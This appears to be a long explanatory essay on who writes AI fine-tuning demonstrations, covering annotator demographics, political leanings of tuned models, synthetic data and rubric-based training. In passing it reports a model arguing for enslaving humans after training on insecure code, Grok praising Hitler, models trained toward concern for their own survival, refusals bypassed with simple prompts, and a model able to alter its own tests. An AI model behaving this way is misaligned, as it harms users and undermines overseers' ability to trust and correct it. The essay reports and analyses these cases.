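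A free-text version would need a better description of how unreliable people write. Ghiasvand and colleagues suggest a reference distribution over tokens, which might come from the base model. The free-text version would also have to distinguish mistakes from style, since a token can be improbable just because the writer chose an unusual word. Otherwise, it would give less weight to people who write in an original way or in a regional variety of English.

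Developers can already use a cruder form of weighting. If fact-checkers find errors in 5% of one person's answers and 30% of another's, the developer can reduce the second person's weight in the loss, or leave out their answers on factual subjects and keep their poems. This requires a record of who wrote each answer, which Dolly's published file lacks. It also works only where the checkers can establish what is correct. On political or moral questions, a method that learns reliability from agreement would treat minority views as mistakes.

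## Whose views does the assistant take on?

Fact-checking can't settle whether an assistant should defend gun control, oppose it or stay out of the argument. Molloy (2026) reports in *The Right's "Liberal Bias" Con Is Alive and Well* that the US vice-president, JD Vance, says the people who build AI will push their politics into every answer. Those people include demonstrators, raters and the researchers who write the guide, and their politics may differ.

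### InstructGPT's contractors

OpenAI sent its contractors a voluntary, anonymous survey, and 19 of about 40 replied. Fourteen were under 35, and none was 65 or older. Seventeen had a university degree. The published percentages imply that 18 people gave their nationality: four Filipinos, four Bangladeshis, three Americans, and one person from each of seven other countries.

If the team had exactly 40 people, 22 of them did not give a nationality, so Filipinos and Bangladeshis together could have made up anywhere from 20% to 75% of it. Like OpenAssistant's survey, this one counted people rather than answers, and it had no questions about politics, religion or income.

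Ouyang and colleagues call the contractors "clearly not representative" of the models' users. They also don't claim that the contractors, the researchers or OpenAI's customers are the right people to set a model's preferences. The customers mattered because they supplied many of the prompts. For most of the project, OpenAI selected them from a waiting list that began with its own employees, which biased the selection towards people in OpenAI's networks.

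Few demonstrations dealt directly with opinions. The contractors labelled 8.6% of the demonstration prompts as requests for opinionated content and 0.3% as requests for a moral judgement. If those rates hold for all 12,725 training prompts, about 40 asked moral questions, or one per contractor. The ranking set contained about 365 such questions. The contractors therefore had more chances to influence the model on moral questions as raters than as writers.

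### Two rounds of selection

The views of the writers depend on who applies and who is selected. InstructGPT's applicants were people who could work in English and found contract work through Upwork or Scale AI. OpenAI then favoured those who agreed with its researchers, including about which political text was sensitive, so a candidate's opinions could affect their screening score.

Suppose half the public thinks an assistant should decline to joke about religion, but 65% of applicants do, because applicants tend to be younger and better educated. If the researchers share this view, applicants who hold it may pass the screening test more often, say 50% of the time compared with 30% for other applicants. About 76% of those hired will then hold it, even though nobody intended to select for it.

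OpenAI published nothing about the views or backgrounds of the candidates it rejected, so outsiders can't tell how much its test contributed. The unscreened raters it hired later liked InstructGPT about as much as the screened ones did. That suggests the test had little effect on people's taste in ordinary answers, but it provides almost no evidence about the few political ones.

### Comparing models with the American public

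Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, compared nine models from OpenAI and another developer, AI21 Labs, with 60 groups of Americans. They took 1,498 multiple-choice questions from 15 polls by Pew Research, put each question to each model, and recorded the probability that the model gave to every option. A model's "opinions" in this study are simply those probabilities. The score for how well a model matches a group on one question is

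$$A = 1 - \frac{W}{N-1}$$

where $N$ is the number of options and $W$ is the average number of steps along the scale that separate the two sets of answers. Suppose a whole group answers "a great deal" on a four-point scale. A model that always chooses the next option down scores 0.67, and one that always chooses "not at all" scores 0. The table shows average scores across all the questions, and the last column is calculated from the other two.

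| Model | Match with conservatives | Match with liberals | Liberal lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| davinci (OpenAI base model) | 0.773 | 0.774 | 0.001 |
| text-davinci-001 | 0.707 | 0.715 | 0.008 |
| text-davinci-002 | 0.748 | 0.767 | 0.019 |
| text-davinci-003 | 0.683 | 0.721 | 0.038 |
| j1-grande (AI21) | 0.800 | 0.786 | −0.014 |
| j1-grande-v2-beta (AI21, tuned) | 0.780 | 0.788 | 0.008 |

OpenAI's base model matched the views of liberals and conservatives equally well, but the company's tuned models matched liberals' views better. The base model came closest to the views of people earning under $30,000, while text-davinci-003, a tuned model, came closest to those of people earning $100,000 or more.

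But text-davinci-003 matched every group, even liberals, less well than the base model did, because it typically gave more than 99% of the probability to one option, whereas the members of any real group disagree. If 60% of a group says yes to a yes-or-no question, a model that always says yes scores only 0.6, while one that is evenly split scores 0.9. The tuned model had moved towards the most common liberal and moderate answers and dropped the minority ones. For example, its answers gave Joe Biden an approval rating above 99%. On religion, though, it matched conservatives best.

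Santurkar and colleagues describe AI21's tuned model as similar to the base models, and it still matched moderates and people on low incomes most closely. But compared with j1-grande, the difference between its liberal and conservative scores moved 0.022 towards liberals, slightly more than the change from davinci to text-davinci-002. OpenAI's models may therefore be less unusual than that description suggests.

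The study compares finished models, so it doesn't separate the influence of demonstrators from that of the ratings and instructions that also came between the base model and text-davinci-003. It also uses multiple-choice questions, and Santurkar and colleagues leave open whether the same leanings would appear when a model writes freely.

### Can demonstrations alone change a model's views?

Fine-tuning experiments come closer to isolating the effect of the text. Ouyang and colleagues describe one by Solaiman and Dennison (2021), who trained language models on a small dataset designed to express particular values. The models' answers to questions then followed those values more closely. Because the values were chosen deliberately, the result doesn't show how much of their own values writers pass on when they are trying to be neutral.

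Training examples can change a model's views on subjects they never mention. After Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on insecure code, it argued for enslaving humans, which no training example had discussed. InstructGPT's demonstrators may therefore have had more than a little influence on its moral answers, even though its training included few moral questions. But the insecure code examples all pushed the model in the same direction, and ordinary writers' answers about recipes and spreadsheets probably don't.

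### What a pool's demographics can and can't predict

Santurkar and colleagues note that OpenAI's tuned models best matched the views of groups that resemble the contractors in OpenAI's survey, who were mostly young and had degrees. In a footnote, they warn against concluding that the contractors caused the match, because OpenAI has not disclosed who worked on its commercial models.

Other details fit the explanation badly:

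- None of the contractors who replied was 65 or older, and the tuned models matched older Americans poorly. But so did the base models, which no contractor had trained.
- Few people who replied were American, so the near-total approval of Biden can hardly be a direct copy of the contractors' own party loyalties.
- The tuned models were a relatively poor match for American Muslims, although Bangladesh, home to four of the 18 people who gave a nationality, is mostly Muslim. This is weaker evidence, since the survey did not ask about religion and American Muslims may answer Pew's questions differently.

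A comparison between companies also casts doubt on nationality and ethnicity as explanations. *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lodoen and Orchard, 2025) reports that Anthropic's annotators were largely white. Yet Santurkar and colleagues review earlier work that found left-leaning answers in models trained on human feedback at more than one developer. Education, age or the researchers' instructions could explain why models trained with such different groups of annotators give similar answers, but so could the models' original training text.

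Studies of individual raters suggest that demographics predict people's judgements poorly. *Beyond Demographics* (2025) fine-tuned language models to predict how particular people would rate texts, and found no relevant association with the raters' backgrounds. A later paper, *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025), notes that the fine-tuned model outperformed one given only the text, but not because of the demographics. It had presumably learned the habits of individual raters. *Beyond Demographics* points out that some studies reporting a benefit from demographics never tested whether an anonymous ID for each person would have worked as well.

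Whose views a model resembles also depends on the questions. *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics* (2025) found that in one dataset, models agreed less often with college-educated, white and male annotators. The pattern differed in other datasets, though models usually behaved alike on the same dataset. A model that resembles graduates on Pew's questions may therefore not resemble them when it judges whether a comment is offensive.

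A developer that wants to know its writers' views would do better to ask them directly. It could have the writers answer some of the Pew questions anonymously, ask the model the same questions before and after SFT, and see whether its answers moved closer to theirs. Asking the model again after preference training would show how the raters' preferences had changed its answers.

### When the guide decides

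Writers' opinions matter less if the guide tells them what to write. Suppose 30 of 40 equally productive writers favour a policy and ten oppose it. Without a rule, 75% of their answers might argue in favour. If the guide tells them to set out both sides, and 90% of answers comply, only 7.5% will argue in favour and 2.5% against. An assistant trained on these answers will almost always set out both sides at low temperature. The writers' views may still influence which side comes first or which claims count as settled.

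A company can also take a position in its guide. For the final evaluation of InstructGPT, OpenAI instructed raters that an answer should not claim Hillary Clinton had served time in prison. If a user asked why she went to jail, the answer was supposed to reject the premise. Raters who believed she had been jailed still had to apply OpenAI's standard.

xAI, which Elon Musk founded as an alternative to what he considered "woke" chatbots, went further. Its training documents told the people it called AI tutors to look for "woke ideology" and "cancel culture", according to Snoswell, in *How do you stop an AI model from turning Nazi?*, which cites an investigation by Business Insider. The documents said that Grok, xAI's assistant, should not impose an opinion that confirms or denies a user's bias. They also said it should not claim that both sides of a debate have merit when they do not. The second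 rule gives whoever decides which debates are one-sided a lot of power. Built In's *Everything You Need to Know About xAI, the Company Behind Grok*, drawing on the same reporting, adds that xAI told reviewers to challenge the chatbot's answers on feminism, socialism and other progressive topics.

These instructions show what xAI wanted, but not how closely the tutors followed them or how much the tutors' work changed Grok. The instructions would tend to make the work of left-leaning and right-leaning tutors more similar, whether the tutors only rated answers or also wrote them for training.

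Developers can also bypass annotators with a system prompt, instructions that the model receives before every conversation. In July 2025, xAI added lines telling Grok to assume that "subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased" and not to avoid politically incorrect claims that were well substantiated. Days later, Grok praised Hitler in posts on X (Czopek, 2025, *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*). Experts told Czopek that both the instructions and the training material had probably contributed. Musk said that Grok had been too compliant with users' prompts.

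The New York Times tracked Grok's answers to an ideology survey over the same period. By 11 July, according to FlowingData (2025), xAI's updates had shifted Grok's answers to the right on more than half the questions, especially those about government and the economy. Answers to about a third had shifted to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion. A company can evidently change a model's political answers quickly, but not always in the direction it wants. The test measured the combined effect of the updates, so it can't separate the effects of new instructions from those of new training.

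Musk Watch reports that in 2023 Musk offered another explanation for Grok's politics, blaming the internet text xAI had trained it on, which he called "overrun with woke nonsense". The base models that Santurkar and colleagues tested were also trained on internet text but did not favour liberals, which counts against this as a general explanation, though Grok's base model could be different.

By late 2026, Grok's answers on elections strongly favored Republicans. Convovo, a research studio led by Tapan Parikh of Cornell University, asked two models to name one candidate, without hedging, in nearly 500 races in the US midterms. *Грок обирає республіканців, а OpenAI обирає демократів* (Сизов, 2026) reports that Grok 4.7 chose the Republican in 92% of its answers and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol chose the Democrat in 97%. OpenAI objected that the researchers had used its developer interface and demanded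 a recommendation. The ordinary ChatGPT and Grok apps refused to choose, but Parikh later got around the refusals with simple prompts and received largely similar recommendations.

These figures don't measure the annotators' politics. Begeek's *Une étude pointe les biais électoraux du chatbot d'Elon Musk* (2026) reports that Grok declined to choose in 27 of 30 cases when it had no web access. Its recommendations therefore depended heavily on what it found online. The researchers also noticed that some of Grok's requests contained extra instructions that users could not see. Training may still have affected the recommendations by influencing which search terms the models chose, but the study can't separate the effects of demonstrators, raters and the companies' instructions.

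### What are annotators for?

Whether a developer should worry about its annotators' politics depends on why it hired them. Coyne distinguishes three jobs for annotators (extension, evidence and authority), and each calls for a different way of choosing people, whether they rate answers or write them.

| Purpose | Whom to choose | Example of a suitable question |
|---|---|---|
| Extend the designers' judgement | People who judge as the designers would | Should the assistant sound excited or neutral? |
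| Give evidence about facts | People with relevant expertise | Is this dose of medicine correct? |
| Give evidence about a community's views | A representative sample, or people who know the community well | Is it offensive to repeat a slur from a song? |
| Exercise authority for the public | A random, representative sample | Should the assistant say who won the 2020 US election, or decline? |

When annotators apply the designers' judgement on their behalf, the designers can overrule them freely. Coyne argues that it is then a mistake to complain that the pool is unrepresentative, since people who think like the designers will probably resemble them in other ways too. Designers should defer more to annotators who provide evidence, because discarding an answer just for being unexpected means ignoring information.

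Authority depends on who the annotators are, not on whether they are right. Coyne compares them to a "mini-legislature". A single annotator has no such standing, but a randomly chosen group might, provided the developer agrees to follow its decisions. One objection is that people can't have authority over a company that hires them and sets their questions. Coyne replies that governments create independent agencies and then submit to their decisions.

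Coyne would let a representative group decide whether the assistant may say who won the 2020 election, because a refusal to say raises questions of democratic legitimacy. But who won is a matter of fact, and a majority could vote to keep the assistant silent about it. OpenAI treated the false story about Clinton as a matter of accuracy and settled it in the guide, which seems the better approach when the facts are clear.

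### Should the pool represent the public?

The case for a representative pool is strongest where informed people keep disagreeing and facts can't settle the matter. If an assistant gives millions of people advice about assisted dying, a few researchers and the contractors who agree with them have no obvious right to choose its position. Including more kinds of people can also reveal harms that the designers would miss. This is a reason for diversity rather than proportional representation, since a small group may know the most about an insult aimed at it. Ouyang and colleagues similarly suggest giving more weight to members of a minority when a text particularly affects them.

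A developer that wants a representative pool first has to decide whether to represent its users, the citizens of one country or the whole world. A random sample of 40 people would also be too small. A view that half the public holds could easily turn up in 35% to 65% of such a sample, and a group that makes up 2% of the public would have a 45% chance of being absent. If *Beyond Demographics* is right, a pool that matches the public's demographics may still not match its opinions. Santurkar and colleagues also point out that an accurate reflection of the public would include its racism.

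Coyne is also concerned that a company can appear to share the blame for harmful answers without giving up control. It can say that the public's representatives decided, while it still writes the instructions and removes people who disagree. Outsiders would have trouble noticing this. In the documents Chalkidis surveyed, it was often unclear who had the authority to set a model's objectives, and developers said little about how annotators' backgrounds might affect the data.

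Even demonstrations from a perfectly representative pool also pose a problem. Suppose 52% of the pool supports a policy, and everyone writes what they think. At temperature 1, a model that fits the pool well will support the policy in 52% of its answers and oppose it in 48%, so the position a user hears will depend on chance. At low temperature, nearly every user will hear the majority's view. A legislature would instead debate the question and agree on one text, which might tell the assistant to explain both positions.

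A representative group would therefore be more useful for writing the guide than for writing the answers. Coyne describes a related method, Collective Constitutional AI, in which an outside body chosen to be representative sets the principles and a model applies them. A developer could let such a body decide how the assistant should handle assisted dying, then hire skilled writers to follow its decision. Testing those writers for agreement would then make sense, as long as the answer key came from that body and not the developer's staff.

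## Do developers still need people to write demonstrations?

Hiring skilled writers makes sense only if they write better answers than a model would. Meta began to doubt that they did in 2023, while it was training Llama 2. It had started with public datasets, and the model improved notably when Meta set aside millions of those examples and used far fewer from its own vendors. Meta stopped collecting demonstrations at 27,540. Touvron and colleagues also observed that the choice of vendor could markedly affect the finished model.

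The researchers then compared the human answers in 180 examples with answers from the newly trained model. To their surprise, the model's answers were often just as good. They don't say how often, or who judged, and their finding about vendors suggests that writers from a better vendor might have written better answers than the model. But Meta had little reason to keep buying answers that its model could already write, so it moved its effort to preference data. It eventually collected 1,418,091 comparisons, more than 50 for every demonstration.

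Meta used those comparisons partly to produce new training answers through a method called rejection sampling. The model wrote several answers to each prompt, a reward model scored them, and Meta fine-tuned the model on the highest-scoring one. One version became worse at writing rhyming lines after training only on answers from the version before it. Meta fixed this by also training on the best answers from all earlier versions.

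### How models took over the writing

By 2024, models were writing most of Meta's training answers. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), people still wrote prompts, and the latest model typically wrote 10 to 30 answers to each one for a reward model to choose from. Raters who compared two answers could also improve the one they preferred, by editing it or telling the model what to change. An edited answer resembles a demonstration, but Meta ranked it above the two originals and used all three to train the reward model. Answers written entirely by people seem to have been rare. Linguists and native speakers supplied only 2.4% of the multilingual data, mostly prompts.

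Rejection sampling works because a model needs to write a good answer only once. If each attempt is acceptable with probability $p$, the chance that $K$ attempts include at least one acceptable answer is

$$1 - (1-p)^K$$

If each attempt has a probability $p$ of 20% of producing a good answer, the chance of getting at least one is 89% in ten attempts and 99.9% in 30. If $p$ is 0.1%, the chance is only 3% in 30 attempts. So a model that writes good answers only occasionally can still supply good training answers, provided the reward model identifies them, but sampling can't reliably supply answers that the model hardly ever gives.

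A reward model can also change style much more than a human reviewer who rejects drafts. In the earlier example, half the drafts contained a bulleted list, and rejections raised that share to 54%. A reward model that always scored lists higher would raise it to 99.9% if it chose from ten attempts per prompt. Meta found too many emojis, exclamation marks and apologies in the data from its early rounds, and wrote rules to remove or limit them.

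For programming, Meta generated more than 2.7 million synthetic examples. The smaller Llama 3 models improved significantly when trained on a larger model's output, but training the largest model on its own output did not help and could make it worse. Meta therefore ran the code and kept only the examples that passed automatic checks and tests. About 20% of the solutions failed at first, and the model corrected them using the error messages. The model also wrote the tests and could change them to suit its code, which makes the check weaker.

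The Allen Institute for AI, which publishes its training data, still used many human answers in 2024. Its researchers assembled 939,344 prompts for Tülu 3 and generally kept an existing answer if a person or a leading model had written it (*Tulu 3*, 2024). GPT-4o wrote most of the other answers. About 12% of the prompts came from OpenAssistant, Aya and No Robots, three collections written largely by people. The researchers also wrote answers to 24 fixed prompts and included each answer ten times.

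A year later, the institute kept the volunteers' questions but replaced their answers. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes about 2.27 million examples for training a reasoning model, including 6,800 with prompts from OpenAssistant and 98,597 with prompts from Aya. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, wrote the reasoning and answers to those prompts.

DeepSeek itself had tried to do without human reasoning. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes an experimental version, R1-Zero, trained without any SFT. The model earned rewards for giving correct answers, in the required format, to problems in subjects such as mathematics and programming. Its score on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, so human examples are evidently unnecessary for problems like these. The paper also argues that imitating human examples caps a model's performance and keeps it from finding better ways to reason, but it presents this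 as a hypothesis.

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese, so DeepSeek brought back human annotators for the public version. They rewrote some of the reasoning in a natural, conversational style. A model then rewrote more, using their versions as a guide, and people checked the results. DeepSeek later fine-tuned the model on 804,745 examples. About 600,000 of these contained reasoning from an earlier version of the model, and DeepSeek kept only attempts that reached the right answer.

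Developers of newer open models borrow even more from one another. For *Olmo Hybrid* (2026), the Allen Institute reused Olmo prompts and had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 write most of the new reasoning. *A.X K1 Technical Report* (2026) describes building Korean data in-house but taking answers from open models. *Motif 3* (2026) reports that most of its SFT data came from Nvidia's Nemotron datasets. Developers of the leading closed models disclose much less, but their spending on experts suggests they may still use more human writing.

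### The choices people still make

When a model writes the answers, developers still have to choose which model, and the best performer isn't always the best choice. *Learning to Learn from Context* (2026) compared several teachers, models whose answers a student model imitates, on a test of learning from unfamiliar documents. The strongest teacher scored 27.0, but its student scored only 19.7. A teacher that scored 23.9 produced the best student, which scored 22.8. Meta's finding that vendors differ markedly therefore seems to apply to models too.

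The model being trained can also write its own examples. In *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026), researchers trained models to show more concern for animals or for their own survival, using reasoning with matched content written either by the model itself or by a Claude model. Claude's reasoning instilled the traits more strongly, but models trained on their own reasoning lost less accuracy on difficult science questions.

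People also write the instructions that the teacher follows. DeepSeek asked for short paragraphs, a conversational tone and reasoning that began with what the user needed. It preferred the first person because users found it more engaging, but acknowledged that this might lead them to trust the model too much. A single model will probably apply such a preference more uniformly than human demonstrators, who would each interpret the writing guide a little differently.

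A few sentences written by people can have a large effect in this way. For Tülu 3, researchers wrote 33 sample instructions with requirements that a program could check, such as a set number of paragraphs, and GPT-4o expanded these into 29,980 examples. When the researchers removed these and other examples built around invented personas, the model's score on following precise instructions fell from 72.8 to 53.6. The drop was this large partly because the samples covered the same 25 kinds of requirement as the test.

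Filters involve judgement as well. For Olmo 3, researchers removed examples that mentioned other developers, and reasoning with too many Chinese characters or signs of "Chinese political values". Someone had to decide what counted as such a value, much as xAI decided what its tutors should call ideology. A filter can also be too strict. When Meta kept only programming answers with perfect marks for correctness and style, Llama 3's test scores fell because the filter had removed too many of the hardest prompts.

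### Can doctors still improve on a model's draft?

OpenAI tested this in 2025 with HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations. A group of 262 doctors from 60 countries helped write about 48,000 criteria for scoring answers, roughly ten per conversation, and GPT-4.1 checked each answer against the criteria. In one part of the study, doctors also wrote answers, some without help and others working from answers by OpenAI's models.

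Answers that doctors wrote without AI help scored lowest, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*. Doctors improved on the answers of models available in September 2024, but about seven months later they did not improve on those of the April 2025 models. The best of the newer models, o3, scored 0.60 on the whole test, compared with 0.32 for GPT-4o in August 2024. OpenAI later reported 0.672 for GPT-5's thinking version, whose answers would be harder still to improve.

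OpenAI cautions that doctors don't normally answer patients in the style of a chatbot. That is a good reason not to use HealthBench to compare doctors with AI models in clinical care. It is a weaker objection to using HealthBench to judge whether developers still need doctors to write demonstrations, because a developer would hire doctors to write in that style.

The scoring is a bigger concern. Suppose a patient describes symptoms of a stroke, and a doctor replies, "Call an ambulance now." If one of ten criteria rewards that advice and the other nine reward details such as warning signs and an explanation of the treatment, the doctor meets only one. A model that covers everything scores far higher, although the patient may need only the advice to call an ambulance. GPT-4.1 graded the answers and was also one of the models compared, so it may have favoured its own way of writing. However,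 OpenAI found that it agreed with doctors about as often as they agreed with each other.

OpenAI's later test, HealthBench Professional, addresses the first problem. *InclusionMed* (2026) describes it as 525 cases based on clinicians' own questions, with physician-written rubrics and an adjustment for length. In 2026, OpenAI also had physicians judge the answers, and it announced that they rated GPT-5.5 Instant above physician-written answers on five criteria, including accuracy. AI-Rx, a healthcare newsletter, suspects that the ratings reward clear communication more than clinical reasoning, though clear communication is a large part of what a demonstration is meant to teach.

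These results are averages, so they don't rule out that some doctors could improve the newer drafts. OpenAI recruited the doctors for their medical knowledge. A developer that also screened them for writing ability, or sent them only drafts that other doctors had judged inadequate, might get a different result. HealthBench also doesn't show what happens when a model trains on the answers. A correction that adds one fact to a good draft might barely change the score but still give the next model information it would otherwise lack.

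### What experts produce instead of answers

Many experts now write the criteria for grading a model's answers. Dzieza's feature, which 科技迷M published in Chinese in October 2026, reports that chatbots trained on ratings had become good at sounding clever but were still too unreliable for much professional work. Programming was the exception, because a computer can check whether code runs. No such check exists for a financial analysis or an advertisement, so AI companies pay professionals to write detailed rubrics. During training, the model tries many answers and receives a higher reward for those that meet more of the criteria.

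The practice seems to be widespread. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) finds similar criteria in the published methods for Kimi K2, GLM-5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V4. The GLM-5 criteria include creativity and expressiveness, which two careful readers may easily judge differently.

People who write rubrics can choose demonstrations without writing any. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes developers who use a rubric to score a model's attempts at a task, then fine-tune on the best attempts as demonstrations.

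| What people produce | Is it a demonstration? | Selection problem that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Rubric | No, but it can select model-written demonstrations | The author may reward thoroughness more than accuracy |
| Task with a checkable result | No, because the model finds its own answer | A wrong answer key rewards mistakes |
| Recorded computer work | Yes, if the model learns to imitate the actions | One person's habits can dominate a small set |
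| Real file and the request behind it | Yes, if the model learns to produce the file | The person who supplies it may not have done all the work |

Rubrics make some of these problems worse. Suppose a lawyer's rubric gives a point for ending with a disclaimer. Every answer the model tries can earn that point, and DeepSeek, for example, had its model try 16 answers to a question at a time. One criterion therefore influences far more text than the lawyer could write. Its influence is also harder to notice, because the training data contain no answers written by the lawyer.

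The choice of authors matters as much for rubrics as it did for demonstrations. The nine people who wrote the human rubrics for *RubricBench* (2026) were practitioners and doctoral candidates in computer science or related fields. Their background suits judging code, but it is narrow for judging safety, which the rubrics also cover, because deciding when an answer is harmful is partly a question of values. A screening test for rubric authors should check whether the answers that score highest under their rubrics are the best ones, since a well-written list of criteria can still reward the wrong things.

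Models are beginning to write rubrics too. *Writer-R1* (2026) trained a small model to produce criteria for creative and other open-ended writing. Three versions of DeepSeek-V3 then revised their answers using either these criteria or human-curated ones. One version scored the same with both sets, and the other two scored slightly higher with the model's criteria, by 0.022 and 0.026 on scores of about 0.85. People who write rubrics may therefore face the same competition from models as people who write demonstrations, but a few years later.

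### The case against paying for human answers

Cost is the most obvious argument for using fewer human demonstrations. The developers of the Ling models used more synthetic data because the supply of human data was shrinking and annotation takes time and money, according to *Every FLOP Counts* (2025). They still started with one to two million examples drawn from human annotators and open sources.

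Synthetic data can also raise scores in fields where experts are expensive. Nvidia reports in *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) that adding synthetic legal datasets to a smaller model's original training raised its average score on a set of legal tasks from 64.6% to 74.7%. Examples written by lawyers might have raised it further, but Nvidia's figures don't include that comparison, and paying lawyers to write such a dataset would be very expensive.

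*It's All Training* (2026) goes further and drops SFT as a separate stage, training small models entirely on synthetic text that already contained instructions and answers. On multiple-choice tests, one of these models scored 16 to 17 points higher than two models of the same design that were trained on Wikipedia or educational documents and then fine-tuned. These models have only 600 million parameters, far fewer than a commercial assistant, but the result suggests that a developer can teach a model to follow instructions from the beginning instead of hiring people to write demonstrations later.

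Good human answers don't always teach the skill behind them. *LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching* (2026) describes a model fine-tuned on teachers' comments on student essays. The teachers asked questions in 27% of their comments, but the model did so in 41.5% of its own and repeated three-word phrases three to four times as often. The researchers conclude that the model copied the teachers' expressions without their judgement about when to use them. A rubric might teach that judgement better by rewarding a question only where it would help the student.

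### Where human writers may still be worth paying

The case for human writers is strongest when the model almost never succeeds at a task. Rejection sampling then yields few or no good answers to train on, and reinforcement learning rarely produces a reward the model can learn from. R1-Zero could learn competition mathematics without demonstrations partly because it already solved 15.6% of the problems when reinforcement learning began.

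The clearest comparison comes from robotics, where a demonstration is a recording of movements. *SynthDemo-RL* (2026) studied tasks on which a robot's model earned no reward, and used a language model to help generate demonstrations. It trained one model on the successful generated demonstrations and another on the same number of human demonstrations with matching starting conditions. The model trained on human demonstrations succeeded 97.7% of the time on average, and the other 56.7%. The movements differed in ways that a check for success could not detect. A text filter that checks only the final answer may also miss what makes an example easy to learn from.

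Developers may not need people to write the whole set, however. *Bridging Frontier Reasoning and Robot Execution* (2026) compared a robot trained on 40 human demonstrations per task with one trained on 20 human and 20 generated demonstrations. Each succeeded in 41 of 80 trials. The researchers did not test the 20 human demonstrations alone, so the generated half may have added little.

Languages with little text online are another reason to hire people. Meta largely avoided machine translation for Llama 3, because translated text can sound unnatural and carry over English-speaking cultural assumptions. It made an exception for mathematics problems, whose language is simple. In a language such as Sindhi, a model is likely to write poor answers and to be poor at judging which of them is best. A developer therefore needs people at least to check the answers. If it must pay a fluent speaker to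 read a bad draft closely, having that person write the answer may cost little more.

Human writers can also keep a new assistant from picking up the habits of older ones. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) reports that some of the synthetic data for an earlier Allen Institute model, OLMo 2, mentioned the date at which a model's knowledge ended. These examples were associated with invented cutoff dates and answers that began "As an AI language model". The researchers removed the examples, but people can filter out only the faults they have noticed. If several developers use the same teacher model, or each other's datasets, an unnoticed error can pass into all their models, and comparing those models with one another won't reveal it.

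A developer gets this independence only if people write the answers themselves. For this purpose, a few hundred answers written under supervision may be more useful than tens of thousands from writers who might be pasting from a chatbot.
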